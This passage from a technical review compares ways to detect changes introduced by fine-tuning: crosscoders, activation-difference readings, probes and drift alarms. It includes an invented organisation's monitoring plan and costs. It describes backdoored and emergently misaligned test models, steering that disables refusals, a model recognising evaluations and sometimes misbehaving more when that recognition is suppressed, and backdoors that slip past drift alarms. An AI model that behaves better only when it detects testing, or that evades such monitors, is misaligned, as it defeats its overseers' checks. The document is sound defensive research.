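An F1 score of 0.40 is the maximum this test allows. Triggers appeared in 20% of the test inputs, and the test counts a latent as active on at most 5%, so recall can't exceed 25%. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The score therefore means that all the inputs on which the latent was most active contained the trigger. The test doesn't measure how the latent would do at a lower threshold, so the 25% recall can't be used to estimate how many triggers it would miss in use.

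The comparison puts crosscoders at a disadvantage. Kumar trained the crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens with a simple penalty on latent activity, and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Kumar also used the trigger labels to select the best of 30,720 latents. An operator who doesn't know the trigger would have to find the same latent by reading examples, which could work only if the text happened to include the trigger. The study is therefore good evidence that the difference contains a clean signal in this small model, but it doesn't show that an operator could discover an unknown backdoor this way.

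### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. Their method keeps the crosscoder's reconstruction of both versions, sets aside 20% of the latents for shared concepts, and adds a term that makes the remaining latents predict the difference:

L_Δ = ‖(x₁ − x₀) − (D₁ − D₀)z_Δ‖²

D₀ and D₁ are the two decoders, and z_Δ is the list of latents with the shared ones set to zero. The shared latents can't reduce this term, so the others have to account for the change.

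The researchers also increased the amount of relevant text in the training data. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran each answer through both models. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

The researchers tested the method on ten deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned a false fact, one had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they examined the three latents with the highest share of their length in the fine-tuned version. They counted the method as successful if steering and the top examples linked one of these latents to the known change.

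| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The method revealed useful detail in some models. In models with emergent misalignment, it separated a latent that controlled harmful advice from one that controlled refusals. Steering against the refusal latent made the model answer harmful requests.

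The score of ten out of ten is somewhat generous. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the latents. For the model that preferred cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and steering the original model made it talk about animals in general. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data in training by default. Leaving it out made little difference, but they tested this on only two kinds of model.

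Kassem and colleagues report no false positives, but they define a false positive as a failure to find any relevant latent, which most people would call a miss. Their test for spurious discoveries compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every latent's share of length was between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent stood out. This is a minimal test because identical copies have identical activations. An operator needs to know what the method finds after harmless fine-tuning, where real differences exist but none is dangerous. Running the method on a few of the benign runs used to set the drift alarm would show this.

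### Reading the activation difference directly

A much simpler method may find the subject of the fine-tuning without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of the model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations separately at each of the first five token positions, which gave a mean shift Δ for each position.

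They then translated these five vectors into words in two ways. They inserted each vector into a prompt that leads the model to name what it represents. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance. They also steered the fine-tuned model with each vector, which made its answers to ordinary requests resemble the fine-tuning data.

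The researchers gave these readings to an investigator built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of a model. They tested the investigator on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and graded its descriptions of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. To earn a 2, a description had to identify roughly the right subject, and higher grades required details.

| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
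|---|---|---|
| Readings and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| No readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method is very good at finding the subject of a change but much less reliable on the details. An operator would still know from the results which questions to ask next, and the method requires only the two models and some ordinary text.

Kassem and colleagues compared their method with the simpler one by giving a grader five top examples and two steered answers for each latent. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the secret word, but the simpler method did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used the simpler method's best published scores instead of running it themselves. The results give no reason to train a crosscoder just to find out what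 a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on.

Autoencoders could still help when a change has several parts or appears only on certain inputs. Delta-Crosscoder separated harmful advice from refusals, but an average difference might not, because it combines all the changes into one vector per position. An average difference could also miss a backdoor that hardly affects unrelated text. These advantages are plausible, but comparisons so far have mostly tested which method can identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and autoencoders have not shown a clear benefit on that task.

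### Whether narrow test models make discovery too easy

The success of such a simple method suggests these test models are unusually easy to read. Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this on three small models that had learned false facts. They replaced the activation's component along the average difference with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three predicted general text better.

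The researchers also compared two fine-tuned chat models with their base versions. These differences were much larger because they included all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the investigator identified the narrow subject about as well as before.

Mixing one general passage into the fine-tuning data for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never exceeded 2. Part of the reason could be that the models had learned less, since fine-tuning also instilled the false facts less strongly, especially in the Llama model. The drop was much smaller in the other two models, so the trace can fade while most of the trained behaviour remains.

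Minder, Slocum and colleagues also found little or no trace after ordinary chat training. A company that fine-tunes on a varied dataset should therefore expect a weaker signal than in these experiments. The ten models used to test Delta-Crosscoder and the GPT-4o models studied with persona latents were also narrowly fine-tuned, so the autoencoder methods may succeed less often after ordinary fine-tuning than their reported rates suggest.

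Autoencoders may nevertheless be most useful after broad fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma and found interpretable latents for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation, so an operator who excludes those tokens could miss much of the change.

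This comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different models and measures. The chat behaviours were also ones anyone would expect of a chat model. A better test would be to hide an unwanted behaviour in a model fine-tuned on varied data, then ask some investigators to find it using an autoencoder and others using only activation differences and ordinary prompts. The AuditBench experiments, in which autoencoders gave little benefit, came closer to this test but did not compare latents before and after fine-tuning.

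### Comparisons in developers' system cards

Developers have also compared checkpoints of models they were preparing to release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes a section on "internals based diffing" in its account of how the model's representations changed during training. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the comparison tracked how behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test emerged during training.

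*Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025), an article on the news site Transformer, quotes the main finding that the model's internal recognition of evaluation scenarios "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model didn't mention it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the relevant features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

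This case is more realistic than the altered test models, because the change arose in a developer's own training. It also matters for the last step of the investigation, because a clean result on fresh prompts may be misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. An operator who finds latents for test recognition can suppress them and repeat the behavioural evaluation.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, covers Anthropic's 2026 work on Claude Mythos Preview and reports that the autoencoder analyses used various early versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one. It also lists as limitations that the autoencoders may be too small to capture every relevant feature and that a feature's effect can change during post-training. A steering result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for the next, so the operator should repeat the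 test on the version that will be released.

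## Comparing costs and choosing a combination of methods

Probes, drift statistics and sparse autoencoders can all use activations from the same model run, and none adds much computation. They differ far more in the labels, reference runs and staff time they need, so those requirements should usually determine which methods to combine.

### Computation per token

A model with 8 billion weights uses each weight about once per token, so processing one token takes roughly 8 billion multiply-adds. If the model's activations have width 4,096, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiply-adds, one for each number in the activation.

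An autoencoder's encoder does as much work as a linear probe for every latent. The Qwen Scope dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested on the base version of Qwen3 8B have 65,536 latents. At width 4,096, encoding one token takes

65,536 × 4,096 = 268,435,456

multiply-adds, about 3.4% of the forward pass. At 16 bits per weight, the encoder occupies 0.54 GB of memory next to the model's 16 GB, which is also about 3.4%.

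Larger dictionaries need proportionally more compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models, with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. A dictionary with a million latents at width 4,096 would need more than 4 billion multiply-adds per token, about half as many as the forward pass.

A monitor that uses only a few latents can avoid most of this computation. If each latent has its own fixed threshold, computing 20 of them takes 81,920 multiply-adds, the same as 20 probes. But a TopK dictionary has to compute all the latents first to find the largest.

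Suppose a service generates 200,000 replies a week, each 300 tokens long. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, counting a multiply-add as two, could encode the week's 60 million tokens with a 65,536-latent autoencoder in under six minutes. The compute needed to run an autoencoder of this size is therefore a poor reason to reject it.

Probing a separate model, as Goodfire does to detect personal information, takes much more computation than probing the main model. Running a copy of Llama 3.1 8B alongside an 8-billion-parameter main model would roughly double the computation. Even so, Goodfire reports that its probes were 10 to 500 times cheaper than language-model judges of comparable accuracy, and that ordinary probes would save as much.

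### Training and labelling a dictionary

Training takes more computation than encoding because it also has to rebuild each activation and update the weights. For an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, training adds about 1.6 billion multiply-adds per token to the model's own 8 billion. Training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours on the same GPU. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar time, about 24 hours on one A100 GPU for each language-model autoencoder. Gao and colleagues estimate that code which skips inactive latents could reduce the autoencoder's share of the computation by up to a factor of six.

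Training autoencoders for every layer is a much bigger project. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) contained more than 400 autoencoders, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, or about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). An operator who needs one layer of one model can expect to need a small fraction of these resources. McDougall and colleagues reduced the work for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models by starting from the base models' dictionaries and training them further on chat data.

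Each latent then needs a description. Published costs vary because they cover different amounts of checking:

- In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent drafted a description, tested it on new text and revised it over four rounds.
- In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote descriptions from 40 examples per latent, without the later testing.
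- In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), researchers spent $5 on describing 540 latents and $45 on scoring the descriptions.
- In *FADE* (2025), researchers tested existing descriptions of 2,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B, which took 72 GPU-hours.

The last column of the table scales each price to a full dictionary.

| Work | Reported cost | Cost for 65,536 latents |
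|---|---|---|
| Describe and revise, small model | $6 per 1,000 | $393 |
| Describe and revise, frontier model (projected) | Under $125 per 1,000 | Under $8,192 |
| Describe only, GPT-5.2 | $0.0235 each | $1,540 |
| Describe and score | $50 for 540 | $6,068 |
| Test existing descriptions | $36 per 1,000 | $2,359 |

Testing the descriptions of latents is worth the effort. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent with the published description "web development instructions". Texts written to match that description didn't activate it at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

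Analysts rarely need descriptions of the whole dictionary. Describing the 100 latents that changed most would cost at most $12.50 at these prices. Checking them would take an analyst about 17 hours at ten minutes each, so the analyst's time is the larger expense.

### The costs side by side

The table compares set-up and running costs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The analyst hours and the one GPU-hour per fine-tuning run are assumptions. The autoencoder column is based on training a new dictionary. A suitable public dictionary would not need training, but it would still need the acceptance test.

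| Cost | Linear probe | Mean-shift alarm | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2,500 replies | None | None for training, some for testing latents |
| Reference runs | None | 19 harmless fine-tuning runs | The same 19, to learn which latents change harmlessly |
| Activation storage at 16 bits | 4.9 GB for 2,000 training replies | 0.94 MB per version for 115 prompts | 4.1 TB for 500 million tokens, if stored |
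| Training compute | A few minutes | 19 GPU-hours | About 27 GPU-hours |
| Multiply-adds per token of live traffic | 4,096 | None | 268 million |
| Analyst time to set up | 60 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| Analyst time after each update | 1 hour to re-test and retrain | Under 1 hour to compare versions | 8 hours to repeat the acceptance test |
| Analyst time to interpret an alarm | 2 minutes per reply | 6 hours of behavioural evaluation | 40 hours per investigation |

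Weekly updates make the difference larger. Over a year, the acceptance test alone would take 416 hours, compared with 52 for maintaining the probe. A team that updates its model twice a year would spend only 16 hours on the acceptance test.

### An illustrative case: weekly LoRA updates

This example uses an invented organisation, with assumed traffic, error rates and staff times. Each week, the organisation fine-tunes the same original 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on updated data. It must detect replies that disclose personal data, and it wants a warning if fine-tuning changes the model in unplanned ways. The fine-tuned model writes 200,000 replies a week, and 200 of them (0.1%) disclose personal data.

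The organisation trains a linear probe on 1,000 replies that contain personal data and 1,000 similar replies that don't. It keeps another 500 replies that contain personal data for testing. The probe scores every token of a reply, averages the scores over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the reply's score.

It sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. If recall is 80%, reviewers receive 160 correct alarms and about 200 false ones a week, which take about 12 hours to check at two minutes each. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 2,160 alarms and 72 hours of work.

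The plan depends on a very accurate probe. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution with equal spread, 80% recall at this threshold requires an AUROC of about 0.997. The probes for personal information that Duan tested had a median AUROC of 0.848, which would give about 5% recall. Those probes read one token at the end of a prompt, so reading every token should help. Goodfire's token-level probe reached an F1 score of 96% on its own task.

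The organisation should therefore run a pilot comparing the probe with a small text classifier before committing to the probe. If the classifier matches the probe's recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, it is the better choice because weekly fine-tuning can't make it out of date. The rest of the case assumes that the probe has higher recall.

Frozen probes for personal information went stale more often than any others in Duan's study, so the organisation retrains and re-tests its probe every week. The labels on the stored replies remain valid, and running all 22,500 replies through the new version takes about 18 minutes of GPU time. Of these replies, 20,000 are harmless, half for setting the threshold and half for checking it.

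A re-test that measured only AUROC could miss a large rise in false positives. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to a 1% false positive rate and then updated the models. In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version raised the rate to 15.12%, although AUROC fell by only 0.006. A similar rise here would mean about 3,000 false alarms and 100 hours of review a week.

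A threshold can also become too strict. When Shire and Kim moved a probe between two releases of Mistral's chat model, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. A team that saw fewer alarms after such an update might think the model had improved.

In their LoRA experiments, the false positive rate depended heavily on the subject of the fine-tuning data. After 25 or 100 steps of training on general instructions, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.4 to 1.6 times its target, compared with 10 to 21 times after the same number of steps on one safety dataset. The organisation should expect more false positives in weeks when it trains on privacy or safety data.

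Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases where Shire and Kim tested this. Recall can still fall, as it did from 39.6% to 35.1% in the Mistral example. Realigning the activations without resetting the threshold was less successful. With one common type of map, the false positive rate remained far from its target in every case.

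The organisation releases an update only if the retrained probe catches at least 75% of the 500 test disclosures and flags no more than 20 of the 10,000 harmless replies reserved for checking. The expected number of false alarms is ten. Because the threshold is itself an estimate from 10,000 replies, chance alone would push the count above 20 in about 2% of checks, or roughly once a year. If an update fails, the previous version stays in service while an analyst looks for the cause.

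The supposedly harmless replies need checking too. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 unchecked replies would contain about ten disclosures, most with very high scores. Under the same assumptions about the scores, these disclosures would raise the threshold enough to cut recall from 80% to about 69%. False alarms would fall, so counting them would not reveal the problem. In a deliberate worst case, Shire and Kim put ten of the highest-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, and the reset probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Reading the 200 highest-scoring replies before using the set would remove most such errors and, at two minutes each, would take just under seven hours.

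Stored replies can't show whether the probe catches disclosures written in a new style. Random checks of live traffic won't help much, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain only 0.2 missed disclosures on average. The organisation therefore gives each new version prompts containing invented customer records and tries to make it reveal them. A text search finds the replies that contain those records, providing new labelled examples at little cost.

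**The drift alarm.** To detect unplanned changes, the organisation runs 115 neutral prompts through the original and new versions and measures the length of the mean shift at a middle layer. The alarm goes off if this shift is longer than those from all 19 harmless runs trained on datasets from earlier weeks. A harmless update has about a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, so the organisation should expect 2.6 false alarms a year. Because it uses the same 19 runs all year, an unlucky set could raise the actual rate to as much as 14.6%, or 7.6 false alarms a year.

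A trait monitor would probably detect harmful drift more reliably, but it needs labelled examples of dangerous runs. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained 12 calibration runs and tested 156 checkpoints with 72 questions each, so they had 11,232 answers to grade. A developer who tested one new version a week with 72 questions would take three years to grade that many. Their monitor makes more sense for a developer who wants to test many checkpoints within each run.

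Labelled reference runs also cover only the kinds of harm they contain. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's weight changes with a bank of reference runs. The method had an AUROC of 0.995 when harmful examples made up 5% of the training data. On models with backdoors, its AUROC was 0.232, which is worse than chance. Adding backdoored runs to the bank raised it to only 0.721.

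For the behavioural evaluation, the organisation asks every new version 72 open-ended questions, whether or not the drift alarm goes off. This test is too small to find rare problems reliably. If 2% of a version's answers were harmful, the test would have a 23% chance of producing no harmful answers.

A drift alarm or a confirmed harmful answer therefore triggers a larger evaluation that gives 1,000 prompts to both versions. This gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of answers. A language model grades the answers, and an analyst spends six hours reading suspicious ones and checking the fine-tuning data.

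A clean evaluation doesn't prove that the drift is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats internal and behavioural tests as complementary, and cites a claim by the developer of another monitor that fine-tuning data with less than 7.5% harmful content doesn't visibly change a model's answers. If that is true, some drift alarms will be correct even though the answers look normal.

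The organisation opens an autoencoder investigation only if three conditions are met. First, the drift alarm must go off again when the organisation repeats the fine-tuning with a different random seed. Second, the training data, the 1,000 answers and a direct reading of the activation difference must all have failed to explain the alarm. Third, the autoencoder's dictionary must pass the acceptance test on the new version. The previous version stays in service until the investigation ends.

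The table adds up the staff time. It allows for six larger evaluations a year (more than the expected number of false drift alarms) and one autoencoder investigation.

| Task | What triggers it | How often | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review probe alarms | Score above the 0.1% threshold | 360 a week | 624 |
| Re-test and retrain the probe | Every update | Weekly | 52 |
| Measure drift and ask 72 questions | Every update | Weekly | 52 |
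| Larger behavioural evaluation | Drift beyond all 19 harmless runs, or a confirmed harmful answer | 6 a year | 36 |
| Autoencoder investigation | Repeated drift with no explanation | 1 a year | 40 |

Reviewing alarms takes 624 of the 804 hours. Halving the probe's false positive rate without losing recall would save about 173 hours a year, which is more time than four autoencoder investigations take. The organisation therefore has more to gain from improving the probe's training data than from cutting the other checks.

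The plan would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the 115 neutral prompts or the 1,000 evaluation prompts. Neither the drift alarm nor the behavioural tests would detect it, so the autoencoder investigation would never begin. The organisation can reduce this risk by searching the fine-tuning data for unusual repeated phrases and limiting who can add to it.

### No labels

If the organisation has no labelled disclosures, it can start with a published text classifier and patterns that match items such as email addresses. Suppose these find half of the 200 disclosures each week. Reviewers then confirm 100 examples a week, and after 15 weeks the organisation has the 1,500 it needs to train and test a probe.

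If the first detector never catches addresses written out in ordinary sentences, these labels will leave them out of both the training and the test data. The probe might then catch 80% of the test disclosures but only 40% of real ones, and the weekly re-test would still show 80%.

Synthetic records are a better starting point, because the organisation knows where it put each name, address and phone number. They should cover every type of personal data and many styles of writing. Goodfire's autoencoder probe generalised better from synthetic to real messages than its other probes did, so a suitable public dictionary would be worth including in the pilot. The organisation still needs a few hundred real replies with checked labels to choose between the candidates.

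A team without labelled replies shouldn't use a latent as a detector just because the latent's description mentions personal data, since the team couldn't measure how many disclosures the latent misses.

The drift alarm doesn't change, because it uses no labels, although someone still has to check that the 19 reference runs were harmless.

### No access to the original model

An organisation that trains its own LoRA adapters normally keeps the original weights, but it may not have them if a supplier provides a model with the adapter already merged. This hardly affects the probe, because the organisation can run its stored replies through the version it has. Without the original weights, however, the organisation can't measure the mean shift from the original model, realign new activations to the original's, or compare latents between the two versions.

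If someone saved the original model's activations on the 115 prompts, the organisation can still measure the shift. The file takes up less than 1 MB, so every developer should save one before retiring a model. The saved activations can only be compared with activations from the same prompts and layer, and the harmless reference runs still need the original model, because they start from it.

Without that file, the organisation can treat the first version it receives as the new reference. It runs the 1,000-prompt evaluation on this version, then fine-tunes it on harmless data 19 times to set a new alarm level, which takes another 19 GPU-hours. If the supplier's model already behaves badly in a way the evaluation misses, that behaviour becomes part of the baseline, and later versions that keep it will seem normal.

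Old replies can provide some evidence about earlier changes. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through a separate model and used its latents to describe differences between datasets. They report that this was cheaper and more reliable than asking a language model to compare the texts. Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate for comparing model versions, so the organisation could try whichever is easier to set up. Both can find only differences that appear in the replies.

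### A validated dictionary already in hand

If the organisation already has a dictionary that passed the acceptance test on a recent version, it can compare latents every week instead of waiting for an unexplained alarm. It should also include a probe on the latents in its pilot, and use that probe if it catches more real disclosures at the same false positive rate.

Checking all the latents separately would produce far too many alarms. With 19 harmless runs, each latent has about a 5% chance of changing more than it did in any of them. Even a harmless update would then flag about

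65,536 / 20 ≈ 3,277

latents a week. A shortlist of 20 latents would still produce an average of one false alarm a week.

The organisation can avoid this by using one alarm for the whole shortlist. It standardises each latent's change by how much that latent varied across the harmless runs, then compares the largest standardised change with the largest from each of those runs. This alarm has about a 5% chance of going off after a harmless update. Together with the original drift alarm, it would cause at most 5.2 false alarms a year on average.

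The shortlist should include latents linked to personal data and to known forms of misalignment. The organisation needs to retest their meaning after every update, because a dictionary that passes on one week's version of the model can fail on the next. Testing 20 latents might take two hours a week, or 104 hours a year. The full acceptance test can wait until the reconstruction error rises or an investigation begins.

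The weekly comparison could still miss a change in a direction that the dictionary lacks. The latents' activations would not shift, and if the change were small, the reconstruction error would hardly rise. The organisation should therefore keep the mean-shift alarm and the 72 questions. The comparison gives earlier and more specific warnings about the concepts on the shortlist, which may justify the extra 104 hours if missing a change would have serious consequences.
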